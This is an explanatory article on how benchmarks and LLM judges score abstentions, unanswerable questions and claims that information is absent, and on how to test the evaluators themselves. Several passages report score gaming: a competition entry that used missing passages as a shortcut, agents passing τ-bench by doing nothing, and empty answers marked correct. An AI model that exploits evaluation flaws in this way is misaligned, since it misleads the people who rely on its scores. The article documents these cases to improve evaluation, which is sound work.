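On an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 1 and any answer scored 0. The final test had 8,862 questions, of which 4,332 were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 48.9. The best system scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. The 66.3 alone doesn't show that the system was less than halfway from that baseline to human performance.

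Each system abstained when its estimated probability that a question was unanswerable passed a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on the development set, where half the questions were unanswerable, compared with a third in the training data. Because the best threshold can depend on this mix, a system tuned on the development set would probably abstain too often for users whose questions nearly all have answers.

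### MTRAG's rule

*MTRAG* applies a similar rule to long answers in conversations. Once its detector, which is over 97% accurate, has picked out the "I don't know" responses, the score depends on the question's label:

| | Full or partial answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable or partly answerable question | Quality score | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | 0 | 1 |

The quality score can come from any of the benchmark's three metrics, one of which is RAGAS faithfulness.

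Take an invented set of 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. A system answers 60 of the 70 with an average quality of 0.8, and abstains on 20 of the 30. Under MTRAG's rule it scores

(60 × 0.8 + 10 × 0 + 20 × 1 + 10 × 0)/100 = 0.68.

If every abstention got full marks, as in TruLens's groundedness prompt, and invented answers still got 0, the same system would score (48 + 10 + 20)/100 = 0.78. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from abstentions on questions it should have answered. A system that always abstained would score 0.30 under MTRAG's rule and 1.00 under the lenient rule.

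MTRAG's rule also implies a threshold for abstaining. Suppose u is the probability that a question is unanswerable, and v is the expected quality of the model's answer if the question is answerable. Answering has an expected score of (1 − u)v and abstaining has an expected score of u, so abstaining scores higher on average only when u > v/(1 + v). With v = 0.8, the model should answer unless the probability that the question is unanswerable is above 44%. If the model knows that a question is answerable, it should guess, as under plain accuracy, unless the designer adds a penalty for wrong answers.

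A model can do well on unanswerable questions just by abstaining too often. On the MTRAG benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B scored better on these questions than most of the other models, which the MTRAG paper attributes to excessive use of "I don't know". MTRAG also measures answerability accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's choice to answer or abstain matched the label. With the right passages supplied, the two Llama models scored 0.78 and 0.71 on this measure, while the other seven scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

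Newer models do better on unanswerable questions. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a successor with more of these questions, found that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models handled them comparatively well, again by often saying "I don't know". Excessive abstention is a less likely explanation this time, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which also had the best overall scores.

A benchmark can accidentally reveal which questions are unanswerable. SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition based on MTRAG, had 507 test questions, 97 of them unanswerable. In the part where the organisers supplied the passages, all 97 came with none. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which chose the best of seven models' responses but replaced it with "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. It therefore scored perfectly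 on the unanswerable questions without judging whether a text contained an answer. One of the seven models, tested without this shortcut, abstained on only 54% of them.

Bondarenko and colleagues' combined system beat the best single model by 0.783 to 0.748 on the whole test, but by only 0.785 to 0.782 on answerable questions. The shortcut probably accounts for much of the difference, though Bondarenko and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain their result, because the combined system also led on answerable questions. Another team finished 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two answer-writing tasks. Its paper, *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), attributes this mainly to the team's failure to plan for unanswerable questions.

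### How the mix of questions changes the result

If the invented set had 30 answerable and 70 unanswerable questions, a program that always abstains would score 0.70 under MTRAG's rule. The invented system would score lower, at 0.67, even though its rates of answering and abstaining are the same as before.

If a is the share of answerable questions, the score is

aA + (1 − a)U,

where A is the average score on answerable questions and U is the average on unanswerable ones. The invented system has A = 48/70 = 0.69 and U = 20/30 = 0.67. Always abstaining has A = 0 and U = 1, so it comes out ahead once fewer than about a third of the questions are answerable.

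The share of unanswerable questions varies widely between published tests. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, it is 1.3% for CoQA, 20% for QuAC, and 50% for the listed versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue. These shares mostly reflect how people built the datasets and are a poor guide to what users ask. A developer should therefore publish A and U separately, so that readers can combine them using their own mix. If 95% of a company's questions are answerable, U hardly affects the average, but the company may still care about U if invented answers are harmful.

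### Trust-Score

An alternative is to treat answering and abstaining as two classes and measure how well the model sorts questions into them. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, do this as part of a metric called Trust-Score. They average the F1 score for refusals and the F1 score for answers.

In the invented set, the system abstains 30 times, 20 of them correctly. It should abstain on 30 questions, so precision and recall are both 20/30 and the F1 for refusals is 0.67. It answers the other 70 questions, 60 of which are answerable. Precision and recall for answers are therefore both 60/70, and the F1 is 0.86. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.76.

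A system that always abstains gets an F1 of 0 for answering, so the average of its two F1 scores can't exceed 0.5, whatever the mix of questions. This limit is useful because the mix differs a lot between the study's datasets. ASQA has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions, while QAMPARI has 295 and 705. Always abstaining would score 0.36 on ASQA and 0.71 on QAMPARI under MTRAG's rule, but only 0.26 and 0.41 on the average of the two F1 scores.

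The average does not measure the quality of the answers. If the invented system had replied to the 60 answerable questions with nonsense, it would still score 0.76. The full Trust-Score makes up for this by averaging this score with two others, for answer correctness and for citations. The total alone may still not show which of the three is weak. Song and colleagues also report the answer rate, which shows whether a model answers nearly everything or nearly nothing.

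### Removing the right answer from the options

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested abstention with two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. One version offers the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Eight models answered each version three times.

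Wilcox and colleagues sort the responses into five categories, because a response to an answerable question can be right, wrong or an abstention:

- N₁: right answer, when it is among the options
- N₂: wrong answer, although the right one is among the options
- N₃: abstention, although the right answer is among the options
- N₄: wrong answer, when the right one is missing
- N₅: abstention, when the right answer is missing

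They calculate six metrics from these counts, where N is the total.

| Metric | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (N₁ + N₅)/N | Whether the credit comes from knowledge or from abstaining |
| Abstention precision | N₅/(N₃ + N₅) | How many invented answers there were |
| Abstention recall | N₅/(N₂ + N₄ + N₅) | Needless abstentions |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of the precision and recall above | Right answers, which don't enter the formula |
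| Abstention rate | (N₃ + N₅)/N | Whether the abstentions were justified |
| Reliable accuracy | N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₄) | How often the model answered |

A model that always abstained would have an abstention recall of 1, because it never gives a wrong answer, and a precision of 0.5. Its abstention F1 would therefore be 0.67, higher than that of the best model in the study, ChatGPT Astra, which scored 0.618. It would also come second on accuracy with 0.50, between ChatGPT Astra (0.541) and Claude Fable 5.1 (0.458). Without this baseline, a reader could easily conclude from the F1 scores that ChatGPT Astra was good at knowing when to abstain.

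The paired design allows a better measure, which is the increase in a model's abstention rate when the right answer is removed. A model that always abstains or always answers scores 0. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions with the right answer present and 74.1% with it missing, a rise of 11.1 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 rose by 10.8 points, from 36.1% to 46.9%. The average rise across the eight models was only 5.05 points, and only these two models had rises that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the difference between the models' abstention rates therefore reflects a general tendency to abstain rather than whether an answer was available.

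Some of the abstentions that Wilcox and colleagues count as false may have been sensible. The published rates imply that ChatGPT Astra was right roughly nine times in ten when the right answer was present and it chose to answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained on those questions and was right about half the time. ChatGPT Astra seems to have declined many questions it was unsure of, which is good behaviour for a user who dislikes errors. A label that records only whether an answer exists can't distinguish these abstentions from needless caution.

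Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert in Arctic science reviewed a sample, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

The next table applies these measures to the invented system, assuming its average quality of 0.8 means that 80% of its answers to answerable questions are right. The table also includes refusal-aware F1, the measure from *Eywa* that gives 0 to a refusal on an answerable question. For this measure, 0.8 is used in place of word overlap.

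| Measure | System, 70 answerable | Always abstain, 70 answerable | System, 30 answerable | Always abstain, 30 answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTRAG's rule | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Full marks for every abstention | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Trust-Score's average of two F1 scores | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Abstention F1 from the Arctic test | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Refusal-aware F1, answerable questions only | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
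| Rise in abstention rate on unanswerable questions | 52 points | 0 | 52 points | 0 |

All the measures except those in the last two rows depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Refusal-aware F1 doesn't count invented answers to unanswerable questions, and the rise in abstention doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a developer would need to report both.

### How scorers treat refusals in LoCoMo

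Results on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, depend heavily on the scorer. The test has 1,986 questions about ten conversations. The answers to 1,540 of them are supposed to be in the conversations, and the other 446 are adversarial questions that a system should decline.

The official-style scorer that *Eywa* describes can credit refusals on answerable questions, and refusal-aware F1 removes this credit. *Eywa* uses refusal-aware F1 only on the answerable categories, since refusing is correct on the adversarial ones. The metric shows whether a system answers when it should, but it can't detect a system that never refuses.

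Other developers have handled the adversarial questions in incompatible ways. *CoMem* (2026) counts a response to an adversarial question as correct if it is empty or matches a rule for recognising refusals, so a system that crashed and returned nothing would get credit. A system that always abstained would score 22.5% on the whole test (446 of 1,986). Two of the six systems the paper compares scored lower, at 22.2% and 16.1%.

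*ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026), a paper from a company with its own memory test, reports the opposite fault in a scoring script from the codebase of Mem0, a memory product. The script marks any response wrong when the reference answer is empty, as it is for 444 of the 446 adversarial questions. On those questions, a correct refusal and an invented answer both score 0. Many developers avoid the problem by dropping these questions. *MemForest* (2026) reports that the public scoring programs it examined cover only the answerable categories. Eywa's headline result of 90.19% also covers only these categories, so it doesn't measure how often Eywa invents an answer when the conversation contains none.

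A good reason to keep the adversarial questions out of the main average is that they can raise the score of a method that discards needed information. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) compared ways of shortening a long conversation to fit a limited memory. The crudest method kept the opening session and the most recent text and discarded the rest. It scored 0.171 on the answerable questions but between 0.72 and 0.86 on the adversarial ones, depending on the conversation. A model that has lost most of the conversation finds no information about anything, so it declines the adversarial questions along with the others. Including the adversarial questions raised the method's overall score from 0.171 to 0.305.

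Leaving out the unanswerable questions loses information, though. In *Route to Remember* (2026), two memory methods scored almost the same on LoCoMo, at 46.9% and 46.4%, and both failed on the adversarial questions. A system that checked and rewrote its answers got 73.1% of those questions right and scored 60.4% overall. The gain came mainly from declining to answer, but a reader who saw only the totals might think the system remembered far more.

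### When the answerability label is wrong

All these scores depend on the labels being correct. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7 had answers. If that rate held across the test set, about 300 questions were mislabeled, and a system that answered them correctly would lose more than three points.

The opposite mistake is to penalise honest abstentions. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a company's blog post, lists 99 errors in the reference answers to the 1,540 answerable questions. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only mentions "this beauty" and the caption of the accompanying picture describes a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search term that an annotator used to find the picture, and memory systems don't receive that term. A system that correctly replies that the conversation doesn't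 name the car scores 0.

Questions that the passages only partly answer don't fit a yes-or-no label. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the passages establish at least one of the facts in the reference answer. A model that declines is therefore wrong even if the passages contain only one of five facts and that fact is of little use alone. MTRAG also gives 0 for declining a partly answerable question. Judging each part separately avoids the problem, but someone has to label every part.

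Some questions call for a request for clarification rather than an answer or an abstention. MTRAG-UN (Rosenthal et al.) includes underspecified questions, such as one about an unnamed fast-food chain, where the best reply asks the user which chain they mean. It scores these separately, with a judge that checks whether the response asks for clarification. The judge was right on 96.2% of 80 responses. A plain four-outcome table would have to miscount a request for clarification as either an answer or an abstention.

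Labels can also depend on which models are tested. Kirichenko and colleagues use questions about changing facts and treat them as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the models' latest knowledge cut-off. Adding a newer model could therefore make an unanswerable question answerable. They create other unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a maths or science problem. These labels are fairly reliable, but SQuAD 2.0's results suggest that automatic methods tend to produce unanswerable questions that are easier to spot.

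A model may also know an answer that the passages lack. Song and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relied heavily on what they had learned in training. Under MTRAG's rule, a model that correctly answers an unanswerable question from memory scores 0. As with other unsupported claims, whether that is fair depends on whether the user restricted the model to the passages.

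Earlier metrics made the opposite error by counting every fact in the reference answer, even those missing from the passages. Suppose the reference answer has four facts and the passages contain two of them. A model that kept to the passages could score at most 2/4, while one that recited all four from memory scored 4/4. Trust-Score counts only the two facts in the passages, so both models score 2/2. Answering from memory no longer raises the score, but this part of Trust-Score doesn't penalise it either.

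### Who is to blame when the search fails

If the answer is in the document collection but the search doesn't find it, the model is right to reply that the retrieved passages don't contain it, but the user is still poorly served.

In MTRAG's full RAG setting, the model gets the top five search results, but the label still depends on what the annotators found when they wrote the conversation, even if the search fails. The best search method retrieved, on average, 52% of the relevant passages in its top five, with 89% for the first question in a conversation and 47% for later ones. Some questions must therefore have reached the models without the passages needed to answer them, and a model that declined to answer those got 0. Another setting supplies the right passages directly, so comparing the two shows how much of the loss comes from the search.

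Trust-Score labels a question answerable or unanswerable based on the passages the model received, so declining after a failed search counts as correct. This is a fairer way to compare models but a bad way to choose a search engine. For example, a collection might contain the answers to 100 questions, and the search might find what is needed for 60 of them. If the model answers those 60 with an average quality of 0.8 and declines the other 40, MTRAG's scoring gives 0.48 when the labels are based on the collection and 0.88 when they are based on the retrieved passages. If the search found nothing and the model declined every question, the score would be 0 with the collection-based labels and 1.00 with the passage-based ones, because every question would count as unanswerable.

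An evaluator can decide where the fault lies by tracing where the answer was lost.

| Where the answer was | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Nowhere in the collection | Nothing; the abstention was correct |
| In the collection, but not in the search results | The search |
| In the search results, but not in the text given to the model | The step that selects or shortens the results |
| In the text given to the model | The model, if it could reasonably have found the answer there |

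Eywa's developers similarly broke down the 59 questions their system got wrong on LongMemEval-S, another memory test. In 12 cases the system had never stored the fact, in 27 the search didn't retrieve it, and in 12 a later step dropped it before the model saw it. Seven questions required combining several memories, and in the one remaining case the model failed to use evidence it had received. A better answering model could therefore have fixed at most eight of the errors.

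## Testing the evaluator before relying on its scores

Tracing a system's errors to their source, as Eywa's developers did, only works if the evaluator counted the errors correctly, so the evaluator needs its own test. Three of the test's four steps take little work because they use responses whose correct verdict is known in advance.

| Step | What to score | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|---|
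| 1. Fixed responses | An empty string, "I don't know" and "No information is available", each given for every question | A score that differs from the one the rules imply, or comes close to a real system's |
| 2. False absence | "No information is available" where the evidence plainly contains the answer | More than a very few acceptances |
| 3. Matched pairs | The same claim of absence with complete and with partial evidence | The same verdict on both |
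| 4. Hand-labelled sample | Real responses, labelled by people who can't see the judge's verdicts | Many errors in any one verdict class, however high the overall agreement |

### Fixed responses

The tester replaces the model with a script that gives the same answer to every question, and works out the expected score before each run. If 30% of the questions are unanswerable, "I don't know" should score exactly 0.30 under MTRAG's rule. A score of 0.34 would mean that the evaluator had credited refusals on 4% of the questions when they should have scored 0. If a groundedness metric excludes "I don't know" from scoring but gives "No information is available" full marks, the judge is probably treating the second answer as a claim about the sources.

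The tests should include a separate run with an empty string as the answer, because software often treats it as a special case. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their own attempts, describes a task whose reference answer was "N/A". The agent looked at a list of projects, left a required check unfinished and returned nothing. The evaluator, which allowed loose matches, marked the empty response correct.

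An agent can earn a substantial score on a published benchmark by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents by checking whether they leave a database in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. In some tasks the right outcome is no change, for example when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) put the retail figure at 5 of 115 tasks. An agent that scores 45% on the airline tasks is therefore only seven percentage points ahead of one that does nothing.

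Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (*Beyond Leaderboards*, 2026) run such a check before tuning any system against a metric, because tuning would otherwise reinforce whatever the metric wrongly rewards. They also found that one of their judges changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when regrading them, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. It is worth scoring each fixed response at least three times to see how much its score varies between runs.

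### False claims of absence

Next, the tester gives the judge questions whose evidence contains the answer, each paired with the response "No information is available." The response is false whether it means that the sources lack the information or that the information doesn't exist, so the judge should reject it every time. If the judge accepts none of n such responses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true acceptance rate is about 3/n. If it accepts none of 100, the rate is therefore probably below 3%, at least for similar questions.

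The tester should sometimes put the answer in the last passage, and sometimes word it differently from the question. The tester should also place the "no information available" sentence in a longer response among several correct facts, since users will often see it that way.

A harder version leaves the answer in the document collection but removes it from the passages the model retrieved. This tests whether the evaluator can detect a failed search. A judge that reads only those passages can't detect one. In a case from *GroundEval*, two frontier judges scored an agent's plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent's log had no record of it retrieving the document the answer depended on.

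### When the program misreads the verdict

If an evaluator accepts every false claim, the fault may be in the program that reads the judge's output. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) describe such a case in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a study of whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Their judge labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two. It also gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters 100% accuracy on its initial answers to trivia questions.

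Aamir and Bin Adil's scoring program recorded all of a model's wrong answers as right. It searched the judge's output for CORRECT before INCORRECT, and the word INCORRECT contains CORRECT. They knew the resulting score was impossible because they had read transcripts with wrong answers in them. They fixed the program by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. In a later screening run, the same model got 46.6% of the questions right.

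The verdict labels used in this area can cause the same error, since a search for SUPPORTED also matches UNSUPPORTED, and a search for SUFFICIENT also matches INSUFFICIENT. Matching whole words fixes both cases, but it would still find SUPPORTED in "NOT SUPPORTED". It is safer to have the judge put one label in a fixed field, and to accept only exact matches to a list and count everything else as an invalid verdict. It also helps to keep the responses separate from the grades, which let Aamir and Bin Adil regrade everything in minutes without running the models again.

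### Matched pairs

The third step uses the matched pairs from *When Absence Is Evidence* to test whether the judge considers how complete the evidence is. For example, the tester might supply three Harlow Bridge reports, all recording passes, with a note that the bridge had three inspections before 2015 in one version and five in the other. The claim "No failure is on record anywhere" is supported in the three-inspection version if the file also says that results are recorded nowhere else. In the five-inspection version, the correct verdict is "insufficient".

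Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and accepts the claim in 95 of the complete versions and 70 of the partial ones. It can be right on both versions in at most 30 pairs, because it wrongly accepts the other 70 partial versions. Its accuracy on individual items is 63% (125 of 200), which may make the failure look less serious. A judge that ignored completeness would accept both versions equally often. Some pairs should imply that the evidence is partial rather than state it, through a title such as "highlights", because the small models tested in *When Absence Is Evidence* did far worse on those.

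### Labelling a sample by hand

Constructed items can't show how often the judge errs on real responses, so people have to label some of those responses. The labelers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the name of the model being evaluated, since either could sway them on a close call.

A random sample usually contains too few items from rare classes. If 1% of claims are refuted, a sample of 200 will have about two. Small counts leave the judge's accuracy uncertain. A judge that is right on 6 of 10 refuted claims could have a true accuracy on such claims anywhere from 26% to 88%, while 60 right out of 100 would narrow the range to 50% to 70%.

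One remedy is to sample the judge's accepted and rejected claims separately, then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a judge accepted 600 of 1,000 claims of absence. A person labels 100 of the accepted claims and finds 60 justified, then labels 100 of the rejected claims and finds 10 justified. Scaled to the full groups, that gives 360 justified claims among the accepted and 40 among the rejected. The judge therefore accepted 360 of 400 justified claims (90%) and 240 of 600 unjustified ones (40%). Without the weighting, these rates would be 86% and 31%, making the judge look stricter than it is.

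Human labels contain errors too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and classed 117 as mislabelled and 159 as ambiguous. Correcting or removing these moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models. The annotators judged whether a model's written reasoning was right, so they may have sided with the model too often. Still, it is worth copying their practice of having two people judge each difficult example and also say whether anything about it was debatable, which separates hard items from careless labels.

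### Why overall agreement misleads

The simplest summary of a hand-labelled sample is the share of items on which the judge and the person agree. When one class is rare, this share can be high even if the judge gets every item in that class wrong. In the next example, a person has labelled 100 claims of absence, 90 as justified and 10 as unjustified.

| Judge | Justified claims accepted | Unjustified claims rejected | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
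|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Lenient | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Careful | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

The careful judge accepts 82 claims and the person accepts 90. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept a claim 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8% of the time and both would reject it 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.756. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.756)/(1 − 0.756) = 0.59. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which agreement was also higher than kappa (80% versus 0.59).

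Kappa has a similar weakness because it also depends on the mix of classes. The judge that accepts 90% of justified claims and 40% of unjustified ones has a kappa of 0.50 if half the claims are justified, but only 0.20 if a tenth are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends averaging the judge's recall for each class, meaning the share of that class it labels correctly. For this judge, the average is (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%, whatever the mix.

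Their example has 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule. One judge caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, while a second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Someone who has to investigate every flag might reasonably prefer the second. For comparing models, though, Collot and colleagues have a good argument for the first. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's rate of accepting good responses and its rate of accepting bad ones. For the judge in the last paragraph, that gap is 90% − 40% = 50 points, so a true difference of 20 points between two models would be measured as 10.

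No average should replace the separate figures. An evaluator with three verdicts should report recall for "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" individually.

### Twenty-one judges compared

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. In each item, the judge chose between two responses. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% raw agreement.

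Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance appears to explain only a small part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which at 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.5. The more likely cause is that their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where one response is always better, the average gap was only about 10 points. Publishing kappa beside raw agreement is still good advice, but the MT-Bench gap is a poor guide to how much chance inflates agreement elsewhere.

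The finding about consistency is more convincing. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it graded the same items (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet when the order of the two responses changed, it switched its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of pairs on the harder JudgeBench. A judge can therefore be highly repeatable and often wrong. If an evaluator grades one response at a time, the tester can instead shuffle the evidence passages and see whether the verdicts change.

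A judge's rank on one benchmark also only weakly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. None of the three benchmarks tests claims of absence, so a judge that does well on them still needs to go through the steps above.

Kappa also fails when every item has the same correct label. RewardBench's usual loader always puts the better response first, which would give every judge a kappa of 0, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order. Kappa is useless for the false-absence test for the same reason, since every claim in that test should be rejected.

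### Fact-checkers and the claims that answer the question

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested judges on material much closer to an evaluator's work. They had language models answer 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, then split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, as of a stated date. They also labelled each claim by importance, as "main" if it directly answered the question, "sub" if it added related information, and "irrelevant" otherwise.

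| | Main | Sub | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Can't be true or false | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |

Six models then acted as fact-checkers, using the text of the page that decided each verdict. All six were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but scored 67.0% on main claims, behind GPT-5.1's 70.7%. Answering "supported" every time would get 54% of the main claims right, and the weakest model, Llama-3.1-Swallow, scored only 56.3%. Main claims are a quarter of the total, so an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on the other claims. A statement that no information exists is usually a main claim, so a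 judge's average accuracy probably overstates how well it judges such statements.

Showing the judge the whole answer can also make it perform worse. When Niwa and colleagues gave judges the question and full response along with the deciding passage, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, a small open model, labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%. The prompt had told it to use the answer only as context. All four open models got much worse, while the two commercial models changed relatively little. This is a problem for "No information is available", because a judge often can't interpret that statement without its context. A tester should run the false-absence step with and without the surrounding answer, and keep the context only if acceptances don't rise.

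The benchmark's labels are unreliable for claims of absence. Under its guidelines, annotators mark a claim such as "Japan's weather agency has not announced this forecast" as supported if none of the ten search results mentions such an announcement. Ten results are rarely complete, so the answer key wrongly treats missing evidence as evidence of absence, and a judge that correctly answered "not enough information" would be marked wrong. Anyone using a labelled dataset to test a judge should first check how its annotators treated missing evidence.

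### Correcting for known errors

Once a tester knows how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true share of justified claims from the share it accepts. Let a be the share of claims it accepts, s the share of justified claims it accepts, f the share of unjustified claims it accepts, and θ the true share that are justified. The accepted claims are a mixture of the two kinds:

a = θs + (1 − θ)f, so θ = (a − f)/(s − f).

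The judge in the hand-labelling example has s = 0.90 and f = 0.40. If it accepts 60% of the claims in a new test set, the true share that are justified is

(0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 40%.

If the evaluator accepts 75% of another system's claims, the same formula gives 70%. The real gap between the two systems is 30 points, twice the 15-point gap in acceptance rates. The formula is the standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

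The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that s is greater than f, and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new set as on the labelled one. The mix of justified and unjustified claims may change, but each kind must be as easy to judge as before. The result is sensitive to these error rates. If f is really 0.50 on the new set, the true share is 25%, not 40%. An estimate well below 0% or above 100% suggests that the error rates differ on the new set.

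The correction also needs many labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f. With 100 labelled claims of each kind and 1,000 judged claims, the 95% interval around the 40% estimate is roughly 26% to 54%. Labelling 200 randomly chosen claims from the new set, without a judge, would give a narrower interval of about 33% to 47%. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' responses, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for corrected scores to be more precise than human labels alone. The correction is more worthwhile when the judge is accurate, or when one labelled set can be reused for many later tests.

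Comparing models is riskier still, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model's style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 3 33 points behind. The shared correction made the result worse because the gap between s and f was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when the gap is small or differs between models.

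### What to publish

A report on an evaluation should include:

- the number of responses in each class (answers, abstentions, reports on the sources, claims of absence and safety refusals), separately for answerable and unanswerable questions;
- the number of claims with each verdict, and the number the judge failed to grade;
- the scores of the always-abstain baseline and the other fixed responses on the same questions;
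- the judge's full prompt, exact version and settings, the date of the run, and the evidence the judge saw;
- the judge's recall for each verdict class against blind human labels, with the number of labels and a statement of whether the scores are corrected;
- the main results under a second judge, preferably from another company.

The version and date matter because companies sometimes change the models behind their services without notice, as Norman and colleagues point out. Ungraded responses also belong in the report. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.5% of 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. If the missing verdicts are mostly on difficult responses, dropping them without comment could make a model look better than it is.

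A second judge shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. In Mohammadi's study, the difference between two models vanished when a second judge scored them. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that either is right. In *SciIntBench*, the two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses but with the human consensus on only about 91%. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on whether 50 responses expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so a majority vote among them would have hidden their leniency.
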